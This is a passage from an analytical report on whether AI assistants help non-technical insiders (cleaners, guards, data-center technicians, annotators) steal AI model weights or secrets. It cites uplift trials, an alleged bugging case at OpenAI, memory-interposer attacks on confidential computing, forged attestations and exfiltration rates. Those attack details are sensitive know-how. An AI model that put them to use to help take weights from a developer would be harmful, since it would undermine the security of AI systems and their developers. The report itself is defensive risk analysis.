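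So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They later calculated that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress even when they didn't finish.

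If AI helped a non-engineer with a physical attack as much as it helped these volunteers, the chance of technical success in the invented example would rise from 0.02 to 0.028, or to only about 0.05 at the top of the range. Working on a server differs from growing cells, so the numbers themselves don't transfer. But a tenfold gain looks much less plausible for physical work than for work on a computer.

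A comparison within biology supports this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on tasks done entirely on a computer. In the laboratory study, participants also had to handle equipment, keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think this may be because people learn such skills better from a demonstration than from text.

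Mistakes are also harder to correct in physical work. An agent whose code fails can read the error message and try again within seconds. A person working with his hands has to notice that something is wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. Models in the trial often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one task, and novices may not have known enough to catch the errors. The participants could try as often as they liked in a fully equipped laboratory, but an insider handling a company's hardware might get only one attempt, on a machine he had never opened, before a colleague returned.

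These limits matter only for physical acts that take skill. Almost anyone can already photograph a screen or pocket a storage device, so AI can't add much to those acts.

The trial may also understate what current models could contribute. Participants began in June 2025 with the models then available and got access to GPT-5 only six weeks later. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. RAND's retest shows that a disappointing result can quickly become obsolete, although much of that improvement presumably came from letting an agent do the typing. A newer assistant may be better at interpreting a photograph of unfamiliar equipment, but the person taking it still has to do the work. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have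 measured how much that would help.

### AI compared with a human accomplice

For an insider who lacks technical skill, AI costs far less than a criminal partner. The Medusa gang wanted to keep most of any ransom, while the agent in RAND's retest solved every challenge for less than $20 in total.

An insider who uses an AI assistant also avoids the risk that a human accomplice will cheat him of his share or turn out to be an undercover police officer. But if the assistant runs on a developer's servers, the developer may notice what he is doing. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its September report and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. After hackers used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies, both Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers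 superpowers* (2026). Developers can't supervise the use of models that people download and run themselves.

Using AI can leave a more complete record than talking to a human accomplice. Coding tools often save users' prompts on the computer where they run, which is how Cisco Talos could study so many attackers. The man in the OALABS case asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which left his full name, location and education in the logs. In the Twitter case, by contrast, investigators never recovered the contents of Abouammo's WhatsApp messages. However, an accomplice can decide to talk, whereas a chat log is useful as evidence only if someone finds it.

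Reliability is harder to compare, because a competent hacker may be much better than an AI assistant and a bad one much worse. Cisco Talos describes a man who used AI to build and run a system for sending bulk email. The AI spent a substantial share of the recovered sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. He knew enough about email to see that some of the system's statistics were implausible and to demand repairs, but someone with no background might have believed them. Assistants also sometimes refuse requests. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had at least one query refused.

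Accomplices also do nontechnical work. The Korean group still needed people to call and text employees of the organizations it had hacked and press them to pay, and an accomplice recruited callers over Telegram. An insider working alone would have to find a buyer for stolen research, or run the extortion or fraud himself if he had stolen customer records. AI can suggest ways to make money from stolen data, as it did for the man in the OALABS case, but a gang like Medusa claims experience in collecting the money. An insider who only wants to damage his employer needs no buyer or ransom, so AI could come much closer to replacing an accomplice for him.

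## Cleaners, guards and maintenance staff in offices

Cleaners, guards and maintenance crews already have permission to be in the building, which no AI assistant can give them. Cleaners often work in the evening or early morning, when whiteboards may still show the day's discussion and someone may have left a screen unlocked. They also empty the bins, so carrying paper out of the office is part of their job.

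A guard may rarely touch a desk, but he can open doors, watch the camera feeds and let in a visitor at night. A maintenance worker can climb a ladder or look behind a television without anyone wondering why. These jobs also limit what an insider can do. A cleaner with forty rooms to finish has little time to read, and her supervisor may notice if she falls behind.

A person with this access could look at things, take them, or leave a device behind. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft treats direct physical access to sensitive systems and planting portable devices as separate routes. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also covers surveillance inside offices. Direct access to a computer is less useful in an office than in a data center, because developers who follow RAND's advice keep no weights on office machines.

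### Looking at desks, screens and whiteboards

Reading what is on desks and screens takes no skill, and a phone makes it easy to keep a copy. In 2016 the Ponemon Institute, a privacy and security research firm, published an experiment on how often this works. A researcher posing as a temporary worker, with a valid badge, visited the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. In full view of the staff, he looked over desks and screens, put papers marked confidential into a briefcase, and photographed a screen. He obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of his attempts, and in 49 percent it took him less than 15 minutes. In about two-thirds of the attempts, nobody challenged or reported him.

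The experiment is ten years old, and its sponsor, 3M, sells filters that stop people from reading a screen from the side. Ponemon also counted staff contact lists as sensitive information, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a visitor would come away with a research secret. About half of what the researcher collected came from employees' screens. Most of those would be off or locked during a night cleaner's shift, though fewer people would be there to notice what the cleaner did.

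It is easier to photograph a whiteboard at an AI company than to recognize whether anything on it matters. Most people couldn't tell a new training method from a textbook formula, so they would have needed an expert to go through the pictures. An AI assistant can now do much of that sorting. This help is easy to overlook because it happens at home, after the visit.

Suppose a cleaner takes 1,000 photographs, of which five show something valuable. Her AI assistant flags four of the five, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 995, or about 50 pictures. She can now offer a buyer 54 photographs instead of 1,000. About one in 14 is valuable, up from one in 200, so the buyer has much less to read, but most of it is still worthless.

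A cleaner can also learn from the results because she returns the next evening, whereas a stranger who talks his way into an office gets one visit. If the AI assistant tells her that the only interesting pictures came from one corner of the third floor, she can start there next time. Even a mediocre assistant could become useful over a few weeks, provided that the researchers in that corner keep leaving their whiteboards full.

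Most of the obstacles that still stop a cleaner are simple. If staff clear their desks and wipe their whiteboards, she has nothing to photograph, whatever software she has at home. Even an unwiped whiteboard won't show the model weights or much of the developer's know-how, which is in code and experiment logs, and a sketch on it may leave out the details that make a method work.

### Taking things away

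Taking something needs no more skill than looking at it, but using it afterward may need a great deal. A printed document can be read immediately. AI could help with it in the same way as with photographs, and could translate it for someone who doesn't read the language well. Waste paper is especially exposed because removing it is part of a cleaner's job. Shredding it or locking it away before the cleaner arrives solves most of the problem.

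If a stolen laptop's disk is properly encrypted, the thief gets the hardware but no data, and an AI assistant can't recover the data for her any more than a human expert could. Encryption is useful against this group because it doesn't depend on the thief being ignorant. Taking a photograph leaves nothing missing, but the owner of a stolen laptop will notice the next morning, and the company can then cut off the laptop's access to internal systems.

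On a normal cleaning round, the technical help described earlier could matter only if the cleaner found an unlocked computer. Without training, she would once have been limited to opening and reading files. With an AI assistant on her phone, she could ask what she was looking at and what else the account might reach. She would still be using someone else's account in the middle of the night, on a system that may record every action. A screen that locks automatically after a few minutes would usually prevent the attempt.

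### Leaving a device behind

The best-known case of a planted device involving office staff is often told wrongly. In 2005 British newspapers reported that thieves had tried to steal about £220 million from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, the previous autumn. The thieves had obtained employees' passwords with keyloggers, which record what a person types. According to early accounts, cleaners, or criminals posing as cleaners, had attached small keylogging devices to the bank's computers.

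At the trial in 2009, the prosecution gave a different account, in which a security supervisor named Kevin O'Donoghue let two hackers into the building after hours and interfered with the cameras. The hackers installed keylogging software, and the gang later used the captured passwords to order transfers to accounts abroad. The transfers failed because someone had filled in the payment forms incorrectly. O'Donoghue went to prison for more than four years, and none of the men convicted was a cleaner.

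If the trial account is right, the insider at the bank was a guard, O'Donoghue. A guard is in some ways more dangerous than a cleaner because he helps run the defenses. O'Donoghue let in the hackers, who had the technical skill, and other members of the gang arranged the accounts that were to receive the money.

Today's AI could plausibly have done part of the hackers' work and might well have caught the mistake in the forms, but it could not have opened foreign accounts in the gang's name or persuaded anyone to hold the money. Many companies also now ask for a second proof of identity at login, so a recorded password is less useful than it was in 2004.

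### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In a more recent case at an AI developer, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They found it during a regular sweep, about two days after somebody had put it there, according to Scripps News (2026). On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI fired him. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not yet proven any of the allegations at trial.

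Prosecutors say that meetings in the conference room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government, and that Alfozan had no authority to enter it (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, according to court papers cited in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the building had recorded Alfozan near it on ten days in September by Gioino's count, or about half a dozen times according to the Associated Press report in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

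After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say it filmed Alfozan on October 5 as he checked behind the television. That day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recorder along with his wallet and identification.

About six weeks before the recorder was found, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. Between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife allegedly asked how to build and conceal a recorder. Some of the questions mentioned technical identifiers associated with the device in the conference room, according to Gulf News. Prosecutors have not charged his wife. In October it was unclear which company's chatbot was used. OpenAI says it used its own models to study the recorder and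 identify who had planted it.

At first there was no sign that the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied its memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt the files. In a November 23 filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. Prosecutors also described a photograph on his phone of what looked like a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

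The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so it can't account for recordings from the whole month. It is unclear how Alfozan made the others, if he did. He may have recorded some of them in meetings he was entitled to attend. OpenAI may therefore have lost more than two days of conversation, even though this recorder was found quickly.

### The court case so far

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The October 27 indictment does not accuse him of trade secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. In October, prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They said he had been in frequent contact with a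 member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and he denies stealing trade secrets for it.

In mid-November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at a hearing on November 24, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and that there were 540 recordings in total. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, still released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

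By early December prosecutors were asking a judge to send Alfozan back to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The court had set the trial for January 20, but the defense planned to ask for more time.

### What the case suggests about people without technical training

If the allegations are true, planting the recorder required only access to the room and a moment behind the television. A cleaner or maintenance worker could have done it more easily than Alfozan, who had no business being there. That is also why camera footage of him near the room counts against him, while footage of a cleaner outside a conference room at nine in the evening would prove almost nothing.

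This would make a guilty cleaner harder to pick out, but it could also bring suspicion on an innocent one merely because she was in the room on the night in question. In this case, any contract staff who cleaned the conference room between September 28 and 30 would have been obvious people to question, though nobody has accused them of anything. A company that keeps good records of who entered each room can use them to clear innocent cleaners as well as to identify a guilty one.

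The case is much weaker evidence that AI can make up for missing skill. A LinkedIn profile in Alfozan's name lists MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and about five years at Meta as a senior systems engineer. Someone with that background could probably have built a recorder without a chatbot, though perhaps more slowly. He would also have been better than most people at asking the right questions and spotting bad answers. To learn what someone without that background could build with a chatbot's help, researchers would need something like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but with electronics instead of cells.

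The chatbot questions that prosecutors cite began on September 24, but the alleged recordings were made throughout the month. Unless Alfozan asked earlier questions, he must have made some of the recordings without the chatbot's help. This is unsurprising, since recording a conversation has been easy for decades and nearly everyone carries a microphone. OpenAI calls the device sophisticated because of its encryption and a data transfer method designed to evade monitoring. An untrained person would most need help with these features, which would make a recorder harder to trace or examine but did not stop the sweep from finding this one.

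AI may have been more useful before and after the recording than during it. The internal AI assistant could tell an employee which rooms important people used. A cleaner would hardly need it, since she sees the name cards and the catering, and she might not have an account. An office assistant who never visits that floor would gain more. But the questions put to the AI left a record, which prosecutors now cite against Alfozan.

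A device in a meeting room records hours of silence and small talk for every useful remark, and someone has to find those remarks afterward. Without transcripts, a person would have to listen to all the audio, and a guard with no technical background might not recognize a useful remark when he heard it. With transcripts, he could search for the name of a partner or a product and ask an AI assistant to explain the passages he didn't follow. Prosecutors mention AI only in connection with the transcripts, so it is unclear whether Alfozan also used it to sort and rename the files. Even so, transcription is the part of the case that someone without his training could most easily repeat.

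The contents of the alleged recordings also help show what premises staff could steal. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. As an engineer on the product team, he presumably had some access to internal systems, yet he allegedly went to considerable trouble to hear what executives said to each other. Strategy and negotiations may never appear in a code repository, and a cleaner may be closer to the executives' conversations than most engineers are.

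Sweeps work equally well against a cleaner, an engineer or a professional spy, because they look for the device and don't depend on suspecting anyone. Their protection depends on their frequency. If a company sweeps a room every seven days and somebody plants a recorder at a random moment, the recorder will stay there for three and a half days on average. A guard who knows the schedule could get nearly the full week. A sweep also finds only what is still in the room, so it would have missed the photograph of the term sheet on Alfozan's phone, which took no engineering.

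## Data-center technicians, hardware suppliers and cloud operators

Most office cleaners never come near the servers that hold a model's weights, but other people look after those servers every day. Technicians who replace failed parts, repair and delivery crews, and electricians touch the machines. Others, such as engineers at cloud companies and hardware vendors, administer the machines over a network and may never enter the building.

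Most people in both groups are already good at one technical trade but often lack the skills of a closely related one. A technician may have replaced thousands of memory modules without learning how a server's firmware (the software built into its hardware) detects tampering. A cloud engineer may know firmware well but have never trained a model. AI assistants are well suited to filling such gaps, because someone who knows half of a subject can ask good questions about the other half and notice some of the bad answers.

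The two groups also start with different kinds of access, and AI can't give either group the other's access, though it can teach them each other's skills. A technician can physically handle a server but often has no account on it, while a remote administrator has an account but can't plug anything in.

### The path of the weights through a server

A server loads the weights from storage drives into its main memory and then into the memory of its accelerators, the specialized processors that run the model. The weights also cross the network, since many servers need a copy and a large model rarely fits on one accelerator. Each server contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or update the machine remotely. The controller doesn't normally hold weights, but whoever controls it has a good deal of power over the server that does.

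| Where | What someone could attempt | Usual protection | Main obstacle | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | Carrying one off | Encryption, with the key kept elsewhere | Getting the key | Almost nothing |
| Main memory | Observing or interfering with memory traffic | Memory encryption, physical security | Equipment, until recently; now expertise and undisturbed time | The software part, more than the hands-on part |
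| Accelerator memory | Removing or tampering with the accelerator | Memory sealed in with the processor | Laboratory equipment and expertise | Little |
| Management controller | Misusing maintenance access | Signed firmware, separate accounts and network | Expertise and permission | Possibly a lot of the expertise |
| Network | Copying weights out | Encryption, monitoring, limits on outgoing data | Time and the risk of detection | Little |

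Accelerator memory is hard for a technician to reach, even with the server open. In the accelerators that run large models, the memory usually sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no separate module to remove. The memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone who steals an accelerator does not get the model.

AI agents are much better at software than at soldering, so they can help a technician more with the management controller's firmware than with physical changes to the hardware. A technician who could never have understood the controller's code can now have an AI explain it. A well-configured controller accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and an AI assistant can't forge the signature. But an operator that skips this check, or uses one password for thousands of controllers, has been relying partly on its technicians not knowing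 how to exploit these weaknesses.

The size of the weights is still the best protection against theft over the network. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and less than three minutes at the 100 gigabits per second that links inside a data center can reach. If the operator limits traffic leaving those servers to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, and the theft would succeed only if the operator missed the transfer for all that time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, the lowest of which includes intrusion detection that can flag unusual transfers.

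### Drives, and a theft from Navy ships

A person can steal a drive without understanding what is on it. Ernesto Saldivar was a civilian contractor at General Dynamics NASSCO, a shipyard in San Diego. Between November 2022 and August 2023, he stole 302 hard drives, two laptops and other electronics from US Navy ships that were in for maintenance, according to the Justice Department's *Shipyard Contractor Sentenced to Prison for Stealing Almost $600,000* (2024). Prosecutors wrote in a memorandum quoted by the Times of San Diego that he worked as a welder and had no legitimate reason to handle the ships' electronics.

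Saldivar put the empty drive trays back in the computer cabinets, and nobody discovered the loss until March 2023. According to the Justice Department's dates, he kept stealing for another five months. Investigators identified him from fingerprints inside the trays and from eBay listings under an account with his home address. They found 120 of the drives in his shed. In July 2024 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

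The equipment was worth $596,997.53, and Saldivar's eBay sales brought in $2,584.98, less than half a percent of that. Two of the drives contained classified military communications, and prosecutors also said that a suspected foreign agent had bought one of the laptops. Saldivar seems to have been selling used electronics with little idea of what the contents might be worth. If the prosecutors are right about the buyer, he didn't need to know, because a person who understood the contents' value could find the equipment through his listings.

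An AI assistant could have helped Saldivar sort his stock of drives only if he could read them. Similarly, a data-center technician who steals an encrypted drive full of weights can sell it only as used hardware. Drives that someone forgot to encrypt are still exposed, which is one reason operators destroy old drives instead of reselling them.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

Drive encryption no longer protects the weights once a server loads them into memory. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at this stage. Processors with this feature encrypt what they write to main memory and keep the keys inside the chip, so even an administrator with full control of the server should see only scrambled data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The processor also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that a remote customer can check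 to confirm that the protection is on.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection on widely used server processors. All three rely on an interposer, a small device that sits between the server's memory and the slot it plugs into.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and colleagues | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Largely the same team as WireTap |
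| Type of memory | DDR4 (older) | DDR4 | DDR5 (current) |
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel server processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time | No figure | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

KU Leuven researchers provided the cost of Battering RAM and say the attack requires limited physical access to the motherboard. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, and presumably don't include building the device or preparing the server.

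Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was a vast overestimate and that a hobbyist could build the paper's version. On RAND's scale of attackers, $170,000 is within the budget of a criminal syndicate (OC3), while $1,000 is the upper limit for an amateur (OC1). AI had no reported part in this drop, which also benefits technicians who don't use AI.

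The attacks exploit a tradeoff in the chips' design. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address looks the same each time, and an observer can recognize repetition without being able to decrypt anything directly. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Server customers wanted to protect up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker encryption as the tradeoff for that increase.

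TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestations but did not demonstrate the theft of a large model's weights. Its device could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so it is far better suited to stealing a short secret than to reading terabytes. But an attacker with an attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. If a developer's systems automatically send weights to any machine that passes the attestation check, they could send the weights to the attacker, who would then not need to extract them through the memory slot.

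The researchers demonstrated a version of this on NVIDIA's confidential computing for accelerators. They passed off an attestation from another computer as their own, then ran programs, including a front end for a language model, with no protection. They did this without breaking into the accelerator's memory. Most of their other targets were blockchain services, in which strangers contribute servers and nobody checks who has physical access to them.

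### The manufacturers' reply, and what has changed since

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same view and planned no mitigation, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to an Ars Technica article republished by Wombatech (2025).

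The reply is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever runs the building, since the manufacturers designed the server versions assuming that the data center's operator would keep attackers away from the hardware. But some customers want confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator's staff. SecurityWeek notes that cloud providers use it to protect data even from malicious insiders, and lists technicians among the people who could carry out Battering RAM. An AI developer that rents servers and relies on this feature is better protected against the cloud company's remote administrators than against a technician who tampers with the memory.

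Nobody has fixed the underlying flaw in processors already in use. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update (the usual way to repair a processor after sale), so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A fix requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) calls waiting for it "not realistic as of 2026".

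The changes so far are workarounds that establish where a server is and who controls it. Some blockchain projects now check that a processor is in a known data center, or keep a list of individual processors they trust. Intel has published a way for operators to sign a statement that a particular processor is theirs, but the tools for it had not yet shipped, according to the Ritual developer's post, apparently written in early 2026. These measures stop someone from running a tampered server at home, but they do much less to stop a technician at an approved data center, because the server he tampers with is already in an approved location.

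### What AI would add to a memory attack

None of these researchers tested whether AI could help an untrained person repeat their work. The Ritual developer describes an interposer attack as "loud" because somebody has to get the equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it on a live server and come back with the data. A technician who works there faces far fewer obstacles, because he is already past the guards and colleagues expect to see him with a server open.

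He would still need to understand what he was doing. The specialists in processor security who developed TEE.fail had to build the device, take control of the server's operating system and reverse engineer part of how it uses memory. Much of the work on the operating system and memory is done on a computer, where agents have improved very quickly. The hands-on work is closer to the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where AI made success on a typical task perhaps 1.4 times as likely.

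The technician's existing trade matters, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose he has an 80 percent chance of managing the hands-on part and a 5 percent chance of managing the software, so his chance of doing both is 4 percent. If AI raises his chance with the software to 50 percent, his overall chance rises to 40 percent. A cleaner has the same chances with the software, but AI raises her chance with the hands-on part only from 10 to 14 percent, so her overall chance rises from 0.5 to 7 percent. AI multiplies her chance by more than his, but he is still almost six times as likely to succeed.

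Both figures are too high for a well-run data center because they don't account for permissions. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as access to the memory slot, and a technician who replaces parts doesn't need to control the operating system. AI could tell him what to do with an administrator's account, but he would still have to steal the account or find an administrator willing to help. An operator can therefore keep much of its protection by never giving one person both kinds of access, or by requiring two people for work on an open server.

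### Administrators who work from a distance

On a server without confidential computing, an administrator with full control can read the contents of memory, including model weights, without touching the hardware. These administrators are already engineers, but AI could still help them identify which of thousands of rented machines run a valuable model, or understand how the model's parts fit together.

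Confidential computing is designed to guard against these administrators, but researchers have also found ways for them to get around it. A team at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious cloud operator could read the memory of protected machines on recent AMD processors and forge attestations. The team told AMD in August 2025, and by April 2026 the company had published guidance and listed firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD could repair this flaw, which remote administrators can exploit, but the one that technicians can exploit will probably last as long as the hardware.

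Customers and employers can also watch what administrators do, if the person watching understands the work. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, which requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore put an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, between the engineer and the system. In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had relied on these escorts for nearly a decade and that they often did not understand what the engineers were doing.

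An engineer in China would open a support request and meet an escort in a video call. The engineer briefly described the work and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's cloud. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. One staffing contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these sessions a month. It advertised escort jobs at a starting wage of $18 an hour, and the main requirement was a security clearance, with technical skills only preferred.

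Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. He thought the damage would be limited, and that escorts at least provided "a recording and a witness". Federal guidelines for maintenance on government premises had called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts reliably had the clearance, but not always the technical qualifications.

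Microsoft told ProPublica that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it had further safeguards, including an internal approval process and automated code reviews. It also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department and reported that the plan contained no reference to foreign engineers.

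Within three days of the story's publication, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*. In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September, ProPublica also reported, the Pentagon banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers.

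No public evidence shows that any of the engineers attacked the systems they maintained. It is also unclear whether other cloud companies used escorts. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond. The case concerns government data, but an AI developer that rents servers or lets a hardware vendor diagnose faults remotely also needs someone to supervise the work. The employee available to join a support call at three in the morning may not understand the work being done.

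The escorts are unusual among non-engineering insiders because they had access to a sensitive system and entered the commands themselves. Before AI, an escort who wanted to do harm would have needed an engineer to write harmful commands for him to paste. An AI agent could now write them, but he would still be using his own account on a system that keeps a log.

AI could help an honest escort just as much. This is one of the few cases in which the same AI help that makes an unskilled insider more capable could also make him much better at his job. An assistant could explain in plain language a script he can't read and point out where it differs from the job the engineer described. That would catch a crude trick like a misleading file name, but it would be less reliable against a skilled engineer who hid something in a large software update. The escort would also need an assistant approved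 for the purpose, since pasting government commands into a public chatbot would itself leak them.

### Tampering before delivery

Someone who can't get into the data center could try to tamper with the equipment before it arrives. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as highly feasible for attackers of every level, but they considered hardware supply-chain attacks much harder for weak attackers (OC1 and OC2).

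In one of the study's examples, a unit of the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, put malware on it and sent it on, according to reports from 2015. The agency had to know which shipment to look for, get hold of it and return it without arousing suspicion. Even the best AI assistant available would not give an amateur access to the shipment.

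AI therefore does little to change the rating for the outsiders described. It can help a supplier's employees more. A delivery driver may be alone with the equipment for hours, and a worker at an assembly plant handles it legitimately every day, but most of them have not known what to change. AI can supply some of that knowledge. It can supply much more for firmware, which a person alters on a computer, than for a circuit board or a chip, which takes tools and often a factory to alter. Signed firmware would also stop some of these attempts.

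The RAND ratings don't cover such an employee, who already has access. There are other reasons to treat the ratings as rough. Only three of the 20 participants specialized in hardware security, and only one in supply-chain attacks. They rated ways of obtaining algorithmic insights, not weights. They also met in May 2025, months before the TEE.fail team showed that equipment thought to cost $170,000 could be built for less than $1,000. That result concerns servers already in operation, but it shows that an obstacle based on price can disappear quickly.

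Even a supplier's employee with the right knowledge would often have to guess where a part is going. It may end up in an AI cluster or in a bank, and an AI assistant can't determine which unless the paperwork shows the destination. The target is easier to identify when orders are marked with a developer's name or when the supplier has only one large customer.

Suppliers can also get into their customers' systems without tampering with hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the breach of the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning vendor, and a breach of the US government's personnel office that began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor. A company that maintains cooling equipment or power supplies in a data center may have a similar remote login, and AI could help one of its employees misuse that login far more than it could help them tamper with hardware.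 AI would be much less useful if the login worked only during approved repairs and didn't lead to the servers that hold the weights.

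## Data annotators and outside evaluators

Data annotators and outside evaluators usually work remotely, submitting data or testing models, whereas a delivery driver who wants to tamper with a server needs physical access to it. Annotators and evaluators could leak what they see on the job or use their accounts to gain unauthorized access. They could also corrupt the data they supply, which takes different skills and leaves different evidence.

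### The people who supply the data

A developer typically contracts with a labelling firm, which may recruit through a subsidiary or subcontractor that pays individuals by the task or the hour. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms, has recruited through the platforms Remotasks and Outlier. OpenAI used another firm, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for less than $2 an hour, according to a TIME investigation in January 2023. Many annotators work at home on their own computers, and the developer may not know their names.

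Some annotation work now requires professional expertise. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A doctor who grades a model's medical answers may know as little about machine learning as someone who labels photographs.

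Annotators see the prompts they work on, the model's answers and a set of instructions. The answers sometimes come from an unreleased model. The instructions may be the most valuable of the three to a competitor, because they show what the developer wants to improve and how it defines a good answer. They are written for people without technical training, so an annotator hardly needs an AI assistant to understand them.

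Instructions can leak without a malicious worker. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept material on projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit.

### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting programs to AI models. Mercor, one of the companies that used it, confirmed a breach in early April. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data. Mercor had not confirmed that figure or the full extent of the exposure, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

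The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The worry was that the hackers had learned how these companies train their models. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its proprietary training data had been exposed.

Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One suit covers more than 40,000 people. If the allegations are right, whoever has the data could see which contractors worked on which projects and offer them money, much as the people behind the Coinbase theft approached support agents.

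Outsiders broke into Mercor through a piece of software, and a contractor at a different company then reportedly used what they had exposed. No public account blames a Mercor contractor for the breach.

### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

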